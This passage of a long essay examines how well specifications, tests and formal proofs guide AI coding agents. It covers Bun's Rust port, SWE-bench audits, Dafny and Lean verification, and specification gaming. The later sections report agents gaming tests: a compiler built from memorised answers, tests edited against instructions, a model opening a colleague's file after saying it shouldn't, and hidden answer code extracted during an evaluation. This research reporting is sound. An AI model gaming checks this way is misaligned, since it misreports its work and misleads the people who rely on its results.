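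The port took 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. It would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents per line of Zig. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* explains that rewrites by hand usually overrun because people keep adding features to the old program in the meantime, and a nine-month estimate can turn into two years. Those features change the specification while the implementers are working from it, which an 11-day port mostly avoids.

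Sumner, the source of this account, works for the company that sells the model, an unreleased version of Claude Fable 5. There is some outside confirmation that the port works. Claude Code has used it since June 2026, and Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside Claude Code. In mid-July, though, Bun's users could get the Rust version only as a pre-release.

### When the specification is code

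Gonzalez could reasonably cite the port in support of the slogan, because the text that let agents reproduce Bun was a very long program. But the team already had that program and hadn't written it as a specification. Nobody tried the port with a shorter description, so we don't know whether one would have been enough.

An old program also defines its bugs as exactly as the behaviour people want, so it is a poor guide to which is which. The last Zig version of Bun leaked about 3 megabytes of memory every time a running program used it to bundle a small project, and after 2,000 builds it was using more than 6.7 gigabytes. A completely faithful translation would have kept the leak. Sumner lists 128 bugs in the old version that the new one fixes.

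Nor does code have a meaning on its own. Most of the 19 regressions that Sumner knows the port introduced came from lines that look the same in Zig and Rust but behave differently. He describes these three, among others:

| What the code was for | Behaviour in Zig | Behaviour in Rust | What users saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sanity check that also added a file to a list | Ran in every build | Disappeared from release builds | Live updating of some React pages broke |
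| Reading text in two-byte units | Ignored an odd byte at the end | Stopped the program | Bun crashed on some text |
| Replacing colour markers in a message | Happened before the program inserted names | Happened afterwards | A stray "r" after a package's name |

In the first case, a reader has to know that Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, while Rust removes everything inside `debug_assert!` from release builds. Programmers who know both languages could have spotted this difference, but it appears nowhere in Bun's code. The other two cases are similar.

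Another regression came from unfinished work. The old program stored long filenames in blocks of 2,048, but an agent had used 64 as a placeholder and left a comment promising to replace it. The smaller blocks cut the number of filenames Bun could hold from 8.4 million to 270,272, which some real projects exceeded. The old code was already clear, so a more detailed specification wouldn't have helped.

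The team has fixed all 19. They are also evidence that the tests were incomplete, because Sumner merged the port only after every test had passed on every platform. The same suite had also missed the old version's bugs. Its 1.4 million checks missed well over a hundred faults that somebody would later care about.

About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the Rust compiler doesn't enforce all its rules about memory. Most of these blocks are a single line that deals with a library written in C or C++. Sumner expects the share to fall, but not to zero.

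### Tests that require unstated details

The three projects had tests that people wrote, or at least chose, to check any implementation. Audits of the SWE-bench collections have shown that tests developers write to check one particular change can make a much worse specification.

Each task in SWE-bench Verified includes a problem report and the tests that came with the human solution. The model gets the report and the project's code, but not the tests. To succeed, its change must pass those tests without breaking the project's existing ones.

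OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives an example from pylint, a tool that checks Python code and can draw diagrams of it. A user complained that the diagrams ignored type hints, notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds, and wanted to see `a : String` in the diagram. The developer who added this wrote a helper function called `get_annotation`, which the tests load by name but the user's report doesn't mention. A model could write code that draws the right diagram and still fail, because without a function of that name the tests stop with an error before they check any diagram.

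In another task, from the mathematics library SymPy, a developer fixed three problems in one change. The task describes only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of 138 hard tasks that its o3 model didn't solve consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests enforced details of one solution, as in the pylint case. In 18.8%, they checked for features that the description left out. The other flawed tasks had different problems. Because the engineers reviewed only hard tasks, the share for the whole collection is lower. The 82 flawed tasks make up about 16% of all 500, and more may exist among those the engineers didn't review.

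OpenAI has a reason to blame these benchmarks for its models' failures because it competes on them, but it also helped create this one. Anyone can look up the examples it cites.

A model can pass an unfair test if it has memorized the original solution. One task from Django, a framework for building websites, requires a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly call for. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1. It also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Having seen the answer is a kind of shared context, but it wouldn't help with a private project.

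OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer collection of tasks. It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, after estimating that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automatic filter first flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Software agents and a researcher then judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. Neither group looked closely at the remaining 445.

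Some prompts omitted requirements or pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Some tests were too strict, and others were so weak that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main issue in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

By then, the best model was passing 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, at least a tenth of all the tasks must be broken ones that the model passed anyway. We can't tell from the score alone whether it guessed what the tests required, remembered the original solution, or benefited from a weak test.

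*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a LessWrong post, reports a separate audit of the whole collection, which found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable, some because the tests required exact class names. OpenAI attributes such flaws to the origin of the tests. Developers wrote them to check a specific change, often after a long discussion with the project's maintainers, and never meant them to define what any correct solution must do. The developer who named a function `get_annotation` had no reason to explain the name to anyone.

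### Tests that leave out what matters

Agents can easily write weak tests. In *Building SQLite with a small swarm*, a developer describes how Claude, Codex and Gemini built a database engine modelled on SQLite in about 19,000 lines of Rust. The engine passes 282 tests, all written by AI. The developer was certain it would fail SQLite's official tests and didn't run them.

A commenter on the post pointed out two simple queries that the new engine gets wrong. In SQL, the language of database queries, "null" stands for a missing value, and combining anything with it should also give null. The new engine instead returns "NULLhello" when a query joins null to the word "hello", and it crashes when a query asks whether null is greater than 5. The agents may have overlooked missing values both when they wrote the engine and when they tested it. SQLite's official test suite would probably have caught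 both errors, because it was written independently of the agents.

Carlini explicitly asked for an optimising compiler, one that makes programs run fast. The compiler he got was checked against outside tests, but even with all its optimisations switched on, it produces less efficient code than GCC does with all of its own switched off. Compiler test suites mainly check that the compiled program does the right thing, which a slow program can do, so a 99% pass rate doesn't measure speed. Carlini did assign an agent to improve the output, and he could also have added speed tests.

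The compiler was also becoming hard to change. Carlini tried to fix several of its limitations but often failed, because new features and fixes kept breaking what already worked. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler framework LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed. One point Willison took from the review is that design and stewardship matter more once AI automates the implementation.

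Another developer threw away a whole program for this reason and started again. In the developer's account, quoted by Willison (2026), AI had written a first prototype that worked well as a proof of concept. AI had also handled the low-level details well, but the code had no coherent overall structure. The developer had kept putting off the important design decisions because an agent could reorganise the code at any time, and the delay did more damage than expected.

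In the same account, Willison (2026) quotes an explanation of why AI did better at code than at design. Code has a right answer, at least locally, because people can check whether it compiles and passes the tests, but nobody can check a design that way. A test can compare a function's output with a known result, but it can't easily detect that a design will make next year's changes take three times as long as they should.

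### Would the maintainers accept it?

A project's maintainers have to care about next year's changes, so METR asked some of them to judge agents' work. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects from SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five models. All but 31 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether they would accept each patch into the project, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

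Maintainers can be inconsistent or strict, so METR also gave them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR counted 68% as a perfect score, so a model would score 50% if the maintainers accepted 34% of its patches.

Even with this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower under maintainer review than under the tests.

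The maintainers gave different kinds of reasons. Some patches didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code, so the tests had missed a fault in behaviour. Others worked but were too long-winded or ignored the project's standards. Naur would have said that these didn't fit the theory of the program. The newer Claude models had fewer of these quality problems than GPT-5.

METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, found much the same with harder tasks. Agents worked on 18 real tasks from two large projects and often wrote code that worked correctly but was hard to use without changes, because of missing tests, poor formatting or low general quality. The human solutions averaged more than 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in the later study.

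METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable patches. Each model had a single attempt, while human contributors usually get comments and revise their work. Better prompts might also have prevented many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. In some ways the study favored the agents, because the maintainers ignored the lack of new tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to provide.

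METR also assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the benchmark's tests. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found many tests that reject correct solutions. To check the assumption, METR had maintainers review 31 failed patches for 27 tasks, and found only one task in which the tests had rejected a valid patch.

OpenAI asked whether a test could reject some correct solution, while METR asked whether the tests had rejected a patch that a maintainer would accept. These results can differ because a patch that fails an unfair test may be bad too. METR's sample was also small, and one case in 27 is compatible with a true rate as high as about 19%. If the tests rejected more good patches than METR assumed, both the benchmark scores and the maintainers' scores would be too low.

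## Can a formal specification close the gap, and who checks it?

A formal condition can cover the inputs that a test suite misses, but few people can write one. Lahiri wants language models to do this work, which he calls intent formalization. Their specifications can take four forms, shown here for the request "find the numbers that two lists have in common".

| Form | Example | How a machine uses it | What success guarantees |
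|---|---|---|---|
| Test | [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10] give [4,5] | Runs the program on these lists | The program is right for these lists |
| Code contract | An assertion that every number in the result occurs in both lists | Checks the assertion each time the program runs | This run met the condition |
| Logical contract | The same condition, stated for all possible lists | Tries to prove that the program meets it | No input can violate the condition |
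| Domain-specific language | A full description in a notation built for such tasks | Generates the program from it | The program does what the description says |

Lahiri says a team can start with a few tests where models would probably interpret the request differently, and add stronger specifications where a failure would be serious, rather than try to prove everything correct. He sees this as a complement to spec-driven development, whose documents remain prose that no tool can mechanically check against the code.

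All four guarantees concern the specification as written, which may not match what the user meant. Lahiri thinks this is the main obstacle, because only the user can say whether a specification is correct.

### The "common elements" specification

One of Lahiri's examples comes from a collection of small programs in Dafny, a language whose verifier tries to prove that a program meets the conditions written into it. GPT-4 wrote a specification for finding the shared elements of two lists, with two conditions:

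- Every number in the result occurs in both lists.
- No number occurs twice in the result.

The researchers who built the collection reviewed this specification by hand and rated it "strong", the highest of their three grades. But the first condition is only an implication. It requires every number in the result to be in both lists, but doesn't require every shared number to be in the result. For the lists in the table, the specification accepts [4,5], but also [4], [5] and the empty list. A program that always returned an empty list could be proved to meet this specification.

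Replacing the implication with an equivalence fixes the specification, because a number is then in the result if and only if it is in both lists. With the ban on repeats, only [4,5] and [5,4] remain, and the request didn't mention order.

Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, found the fault automatically. He calls a specification sound if it accepts correct results and complete if it rejects incorrect ones. Nobody can try every result, so he measures both properties against a set of tests, each pairing an input with a correct output:

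- Soundness: the specification accepts the correct output of every test.
- Completeness: a tool alters the outputs to make them wrong, and the score is the number of altered outputs that the specification rejects, divided by the number it was tried on.

A specification that accepts every output is sound but scores zero for completeness. A self-contradictory specification rejects every altered output, but also every correct one. A team can compute both measures without a program, so it can check a specification before any code exists.

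The common-elements specification scored 0.6. The tool made up to five different alterations to each list, either dropping a number or inserting a random one. Inserting a number into [4,5] always violates a condition, because the new number is either a repeat or missing from one of the inputs, but dropping a number never does. Only two different drops are possible, so with three insertions the specification rejects three alterations out of five. Had all five been insertions, the faulty specification would have scored a perfect 1. The score is therefore only as reliable as the choice of alterations, and Lahiri accepts that they need to resemble the mistakes that people and models really make.

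The method exposed other faults that reviewers had missed. A specification for the largest difference between two numbers in a list required only that no difference exceed the result, so an answer that was far too large would pass. Some of the tests were also wrong, including one that gave the cube of 5 as 25. When Lahiri reported these results, his tool could handle only 64 of the collection's 153 specifications.

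*MutDafny* (2025) describes a related method that introduces a fault into the program instead of altering its output. If the verifier still accepts the program, the specification is too weak to exclude that fault.

### Asking about results instead of formulas

Most users couldn't spot a missing equivalence in a formula, but they might notice that [4] is the wrong answer. TiCoder, the research tool that asks users to judge proposed tests, relies on this. A language model writes a number of candidate programs and tests for the same request. The tool runs every test on every program and gives each test a score:

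score = min(passes, failures) / max(passes, failures)

A test that every program passes scores 0, and one that divides the programs evenly scores 1. The tool shows the user the test with the highest score. If that test divides the programs evenly, either answer from the user eliminates half of them.

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a function that should recognise sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore. Candidate programs disagree about "aa_bb_cc", so TiCoder prompts the user to say whether the function should accept it. A user who wants exactly two sequences says no.

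A study of the idea gave 15 participants three short Python tasks each. Every task had five candidate programs, four of them faulty, and participants had to say which program was correct, if any. In one task they saw only the programs. In another they first approved or rejected two tests, and in the third they first supplied the expected results of two tests.

| What participants did first | Correct evaluations | Reported mental load (0–100) |
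|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40% | 45.5 |
| Approved or rejected tests | 84% | 28.0 |
| Supplied the expected results | 64% | 29.5 |

The rise from 40% to 84% is statistically significant, but the rise to 64% isn't. Lahiri's later article calls the participants professional developers, but the original paper lists only six of the 15 as working in industry and nine as academics.

The researchers chose tests that eliminated at least one wrong program, so a participant who judged them correctly had three or four programs left instead of five. A random pick would then be right 25% to 33% of the time instead of 20%, so elimination alone doesn't explain the improvement. But the researchers told participants what each function should do and answered their questions about it. The study therefore shows that tests help people recognise code that fits a known intent, but not how often a test makes users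 notice something they hadn't decided.

Users can also give wrong answers. One task was to find the smallest missing number in a sorted list, counting from 0. For [1,2,4,6] the answer is 0, and everyone who saw a test with that answer approved it. Half of those who had to supply the answer themselves said 3. If the model had proposed 3, some users might have approved it. A wrong answer removes every correct program from the candidates, so Fakhoury and colleagues want users to be able to skip a question.

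In a larger experiment, a simulated user used the reference solution to answer questions, so it never made a mistake, and the results are upper limits for real users. After one question, the share of exercises for which GPT-4's top-ranked program was correct rose from 67% to 82% on one benchmark and from 61% to 76% on another.

TiCoder looks for disagreement among candidate programs, so it can't find an assumption they all share. In the rate-limiter exercise, all six programs wrongly allowed a request for zero tokens. A test of that case would have scored 0, giving TiCoder no basis for showing it.

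### Conditions from comments and standards

Existing software often comes with prose that a model can formalize. Endres and colleagues had models write postconditions for Java functions that once contained real bugs, based on the functions' comments. One comment limited the number of characters per line, but the function sometimes produced longer lines. Without seeing the faulty code, GPT-4 wrote a postcondition that no line may exceed the limit, and this caught the bug.

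Across all models and prompts, the conditions caught 64 of 525 bugs, or about one in eight. GPT-4's best setting caught 47, or 9%. A condition counted as catching a bug only if the corrected program passed it and the faulty one didn't, but a developer who is still looking for a bug has no corrected program to compare with. In GPT-4's best setting, 73% of conditions compiled but only 39% accepted the corrected program's behaviour, so about a third compiled but would have flagged correct code as faulty.

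*3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) goes as far as generating the program. The system reads the documents that define internet standards and writes a description of each message format in 3D, a small domain-specific language. An existing tool then turns the description into C code, with a proof that the code accepts exactly the messages the description allows.

The description may still be wrong. Most network standards put the more significant byte of a two-byte number first. If a description reverses this order, the verified code will read 1,460 as 46,085. To catch such errors, 3DGen generates some messages that its description accepts and others that it rejects, then checks whether Wireshark, a widely used program for analysing network traffic, gives the same results.

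3DGen produced parsers, programs that read and check messages, for 20 formats. Human experts had also written descriptions for seven formats, and 3DGen showed that three were wrong. But two of its own descriptions agreed with Wireshark on every test while leaving out a rule that the human version contained. In 11 cases it found rules in the standards that Wireshark doesn't enforce, so Wireshark, which supplied the expected answers for the tests, was itself too lenient.

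### Proofs of AI-written programs

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models write programs together with proofs when given a formal specification. Nine models from mid-2025 were tested, and a task counted as solved if at least one of them succeeded. By that measure, they solved 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean, a language for both programs and mathematical proofs. Newer models probably do better. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines of code.

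The researchers then inspected a sample of the successes and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. These proofs were valid, but they didn't show that the program did the original task. When a weak specification allowed a trivial program, the models often wrote one.

*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026) reports a project well beyond exercises, in which Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, from C into Lean with little human guidance. De Moura is Lean's chief architect and has an interest in its success. The main theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original data. According to AI Engineer (2026), the proof is 32,000 lines long.

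The theorem covers only data smaller than one gibibyte. The plain-language requirement had no such limit, but Claude added it to make the proof easier to complete. Lean (2026) shows a later version in which the caller sets the limit.

The theorem also doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller, so two functions that return their input unchanged would satisfy it. The new library passed zlib's existing tests too, which should rule out anything so useless. The case for the library therefore rests on the tests as well as the proof.

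*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* is an account of an attempt to break this library. Its author removed the theorems and documentation, so that a Claude agent wouldn't know that the code was verified, and had the agent bombard it with malformed input. In 105 million runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code. It found two faults elsewhere:

- The part that reads ZIP archives trusted the file sizes stated inside them. A 156-byte file that claimed to contain several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. Nobody had proved anything about this part.
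- Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program depends on, added 24 bytes to each requested block of memory. For the largest possible request, the sum wrapped around to 23 bytes, and the program could then write past the end of a tiny block.

The first fault is an example of what *The Specification Spectrum* calls the boundary problem, in which a verified core has to work with unverified code around it. The second is harder to avoid, because the proof assumes that the runtime works.

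The proof checker can also be faulty. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug in every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1 that let it show a bogus proof as checked. Several groups have written independent checkers for Lean proofs, which helps if they don't share the bug. In the newsletter Computer Things, Hillel Wayne considers such bugs much rarer than the other ways verified code goes wrong, such as proving the wrong property. His example is a function called `inc`, which should add one but subtracts one. It satisfies its declared type because it takes and returns an integer.

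### Who checks the specification?

A second model could formalize the same text independently, and any disagreement would show where the text needs a human decision. Maji (2026) tried this in *When Verification Is Not Agreement* with the numerical entry criteria of 96 clinical trials. One model turned the text into a Dafny condition, and another wrote a program from the same text without seeing the numbers in that condition. Dafny then checked whether the two matched.

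When GPT-4.1-mini played both roles, its two outputs matched in 59.3% of the cases that Maji could compare. The strongest pair of models matched in 34.4%, and in 42.7% they extracted incompatible limits for the same quantity. But Maji had told the first model to follow the wording literally and the second to infer what the doctors meant. If a trial asks for patients "over 18", the first might exclude 18-year-olds and the second include them. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from the instructions, so the figures don't measure how often models misread a text.

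Agreement can be misleading too. In an earlier version of the experiment, both models started from the same list of extracted facts, and 50 of 52 programs passed on the first attempt. If that list had contained a mistake, both models would have copied it.

Somebody therefore has to judge the specification. De Moura argues that this is the easier job, because a specification is simpler to write than a fast program. Where a formula would be hard to read, he suggests a slow program that is obviously correct. To find the common elements of two lists, the program could go through the first list and keep each number that also occurs in the second and isn't yet in the result. A programmer can read this in seconds and try it out. An AI then writes a fast version and proves that the two are equivalent. The slow program also fixes the order of the result, so a fast version that returned [5,4] would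 fail unless the proof ignored order.

Benjamin Livshits, a computer scientist, doubts that the specification will be simple. *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete formal specification of a chaotic real-world application is often longer and much harder to write than the application itself. Livshits calls this "specification inversion". He gives no measurements, and the seL4 specification was shorter than its code, though seL4 is a favourable example. De Moura says that zlib is simpler than a database, partly because it has a clean written standard. De Moura's argument is strongest for components like zlib, while Livshits's is strongest for business applications with hundreds of arbitrary rules and exceptions. Livshits recommends proofs for selected parts, with strict types and broader automatic tests elsewhere.

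Even a short specification can be hard to judge. The one for common elements has only two conditions, and its expert reviewers still missed the fault. De Moura says that a failed proof exposes wrong assumptions. This works when the program and the specification conflict, but a missing requirement makes the proof easier, so the proof doesn't fail.

He also suggests that AI could explain formal specifications in plain language. This would help people who can't read Dafny, but the explanation "every number in the result occurs in both lists" sounds as complete as the formula did. It would be more useful to tell the user that the specification accepts an empty list and ask whether that is right. A user can answer this without knowing logic. If the answer is no, the model can add the missing condition, and a proof can then cover every input.

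A tool would still have to choose a few such questions from a vast number of possible ones. Lahiri's list of open problems includes this choice and the fact that most results so far concern small, self-contained functions. He asks what a postcondition would mean for a program that keeps responding to outside events.

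## What if the agent meets the wording and misses the purpose?

Hillel Wayne's standard for a sufficient specification assumes an implementer who acts in good faith. Without good faith, very few specifications would meet it, because a program could return the expected answers to the examples it was given. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) had agents build large programs and test them as they went. One agent did this with a 2,900-line "compiler" that recognised the test inputs and looked up memorised answers.

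Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the stated measure of success while defeating its purpose. Researchers often call it reward hacking, especially when the measure is the reward used to train the system. It long predates language models. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) mentions a 1998 program meant to learn to land aircraft in a simulator. The program applied a force so large that it overflowed the simulator's arithmetic and registered as zero, which earned a perfect score.

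The landing program had only its score, which wasn't enough to work out what its designers wanted. A coding agent has much more information, from the prompt, the project and its training, so a wrong guess is innocent only if that information made it reasonable. The agent that built infinite scroll in answer to "could we paginate?" guessed wrong, but the guess was reasonable because many users would have accepted the result. Nobody who asks for a compiler wants a table of test answers, and an agent that can write such a table has enough information to recognize that, so writing one isn't an innocent mistake.

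Some cases are harder to classify. For example, the empty functions Claude wrote to get Bun to compile may have been placeholders to fill in later. It matters whether an agent guessed wrong or gamed the specification, because more information can correct a wrong guess, but an agent that has all the information it needs may still game the specification.

### Why a harder search makes gaps matter more

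Suppose that each attempt at a task has a probability *h* of producing an honest solution that passes the tests, and a probability *s* of producing a shortcut that passes them. If the agent stops at the first pass, the share of passing results that are shortcuts is

*s* / (*h* + *s*).

On an easy task where *h* is 20% and *s* is 1%, about 5% of passing results are shortcuts. On a hard task where *h* is 0.1% and *s* is still 1%, the share is 91%.

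Persistence also affects how often an agent delivers a shortcut. On the hard task, an agent that makes one attempt delivers a shortcut 1% of the time, while one allowed up to 100 independent attempts delivers one 61% of the time, with the same instruction and tests. Real attempts aren't independent, and an agent that recognises and discards shortcuts could search indefinitely without harm. But a persistent agent that accepts anything that passes the tests will find gaps that a less persistent one would miss.

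SpecBench measures the gap between passing tests and working software. Each of its 30 tasks comes with a written specification and a set of visible tests that check one feature at a time. A hidden set checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows in separate queries, while a hidden test does both in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both sets, so the hidden tests don't depend on anything unstated.

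The agents passed nearly all the visible tests. The largest gap between the visible and hidden pass rates was 21 percentage points for tasks whose reference program has fewer than 10,000 lines. It reached 100 points for those above 25,000 lines, where a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, which is too broad. An agent may build every feature honestly but fail to make them work together. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but greater skill would explain that just as well as greater honesty. Either way, the person who wrote the specification gets a broken program with a perfect test report.

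### Tests that contradict the task

Zhong and colleagues separated gaming the tests from lack of skill by making tasks that no honest solution can pass. They had a language model alter the tests for 103 hard programming exercises and 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In one version of each task, a single test requires a wrong result, for example 3 where the description implies 2. In the other, the correct test stays and a wrong test contradicts it. For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers checked that neither the original human solution nor an unchanged program could pass.

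The prompt told models to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. A model could therefore pass only by violating its instructions, so the ideal score is zero. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong test and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the exercises with one wrong test.

The wording of the prompt made a large difference on the exercises. With contradictory tests, GPT-5's pass rate was 92% under a looser prompt and 1% under the strictest, while OpenAI's o3 fell from more than 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt asked for a function that follows the description and passes all the tests, so a model that passed was following one of two instructions that couldn't both be met. But the rates were also above 85% with a prompt that didn't mention passing. On the SWE-bench tasks, stricter wording only reduced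 GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%.

Letting models end the task by flagging it for a human worked better there. GPT-5's rate of gaming the tests fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. The standard setup kept reporting failures and asking for more attempts, so the models may have gamed the tests partly because they had no acceptable way to stop.

Models gamed the impossible versions of easy tasks more often than those of hard ones. Because *h* is zero for every impossible task, this difference depends only on *s*. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut requires some understanding of the code, which is easier to gain on an easy task.

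Some passes broke the wording of the instructions but still served their purpose. In one task, the altered test wrongly required that copying an object change a part that should stay the same. Claude Sonnet 3.7 edited the test to require the opposite and left a comment explaining why. It disobeyed two instructions, to leave the tests alone and to stop, but a developer who wanted correct software might well have approved.

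### Newer agents and unwritten rules

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CheatBench*, make the same criticism of tests that contradict each other. Their benchmark, from the Center for AI Safety, uses tasks that appear possible but also offer a way to cheat. In one, an agent has to work out from visual clues where a photograph was taken. The photo's metadata points to a file with the exact coordinates. Noticing the pointer is allowed, but trying to read the file counts as cheating. The prompt doesn't forbid this, but it describes a tournament in which players rely on visual clues and geographic knowledge. *CheatBench* argues that this description is enough, just as an interviewer doesn't have to list every way of cheating.

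Cheating rates averaged over ten kinds of task in September 2026 ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, with GPT-6 Astra at 47%. The average poorly predicts the rate on any one kind of task. GPT-6 Sol scored 72% overall but 0% in software engineering, where cheating meant looking for the existing fix in the project's history. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which planted exploitable flaws in text games, also found that a model's rate in one setting didn't predict its rate in another. A low score shows only that an agent didn't take the opportunities the researchers had planned.

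Some of the cheating in such tests comes from unclear instructions. Another group's chess task asked agents to beat the best chess algorithms, and an agent could reasonably think that this allowed it to use a chess program. Cheating fell sharply when Phan and colleagues changed one sentence so that agents had to show their chess ability against other players.

Claude Opus 5 was given a protein-design task, supposedly by a manager who wanted to assess its abilities. After a checking tool had rejected seven of its designs, the agent found a colleague's submission. It wrote that using this work would misrepresent its abilities and that it shouldn't look, but it opened the file in its next step. Adding "Don't cheat!" or a reminder to submit one's own work often reduced cheating but didn't reliably prevent it, and Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated more when reminded to submit its own work.

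Cheating can also make it impossible to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The time horizon estimate depends on how METR counts such runs.

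| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest estimate is at least 23 times the lowest. Leaving the runs out doesn't solve the problem, because it removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. METR considers none of the three figures robust, and says the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

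### Why contracts work although they are incomplete

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares the instructions we give a machine to a contract. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every possible situation. Economists and legal scholars have long considered such contracts impractical, because people can't foresee every situation or describe each one unambiguously, and writing everything down would be too expensive. Courts also can't verify some facts. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop, or rotten peas.

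Suppose an employer pays a worker for each box carried across a room, and a vase later appears in the way. The contract doesn't mention vases, but the worker walks around the vase. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain that the worker's contract also has implied terms, which come from customs and laws. If the worker breaks the vase, the employer may deduct the cost or fire them, other people may refuse to hire them, and they may feel ashamed. Both sides know this in advance, so they can agree to a contract with gaps.

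Such rules are hard to program in because they depend on the situation. If the boxes contain urgent medical supplies, breaking the vase may be right. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore wanted machines to predict what a community would condemn and to count that condemnation against an action. Language models have made much more progress on prediction. Claude Opus 5 stated the implied term about the colleague's file correctly and then broke it. A human candidate who did the same would risk losing the job, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that such penalties are difficult to apply to a machine.

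They also take a warning from economics about rewarding what is easy to measure. If schools pay teachers according to test scores, teachers may spend time on test preparation instead of creative problem-solving. A fixed salary can therefore be better, even though it weakens the incentive to raise scores. Similarly, a coding agent that gets credit only for passing tests may neglect readable code and sound design. In ImpossibleBench, hiding the tests nearly eliminated gaming, but models also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks because they lost useful information that the tests had provided.

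### How long would a safe wish be?

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky gives an extreme example of an incomplete specification. He imagines an Outcome Pump, a device that brings about any physically possible outcome its user specifies. It has no mind and doesn't understand English. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building sets it to move her as far as possible from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. If the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

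Adding more exceptions doesn't solve this, because the user can't foresee every route to the specified outcome. The user also cares about her health, her state of mind, the other people in the building, and how to weigh these against each other. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

The argument is strong for a device that considers every possible outcome and has no values of its own. It applies less directly to a language model, which learned from what people write and do. A model asked to get someone out of a burning building is likely to suggest calling the fire brigade, and its first attempt at a program usually resembles one that somebody might want. Long searches and training that rewards only success can take an agent further from familiar solutions, and then Yudkowsky's warning applies more strongly.

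Yudkowsky accepts that a wish doesn't have to be long if the implementer already has our values, and adds that we wouldn't need to wish at all if it shared all our criteria. But the implementer would also need the facts. An agent that cared about the warehouse's customers as much as the owner does might still delete the two-second pause, because nobody had told it that the warehouse loses orders without it.

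### Understanding a request and acting on it

Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argues that language models should make researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, more optimistic about aligning AI with human values. Barnett observes that GPT-4 generally does what he intends rather than what he literally asks for, and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions. MIRI had considered it hard to specify a function that distinguishes good outcomes from bad ones. Barnett argues that people will soon be able to ask a model instead, and get answers about as good as an average person's.

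In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky wrote that he had never claimed a very intelligent machine would fail to understand human values. His essay is about how much a machine has to want, not what it can predict. Barnett had already agreed that MIRI never expected machines to lack this understanding, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. Barnett's distinction between two ways an instruction can fail is the part of the dispute that matters here. The instruction may not capture what the person wants, or the implementer may be unwilling to follow it.

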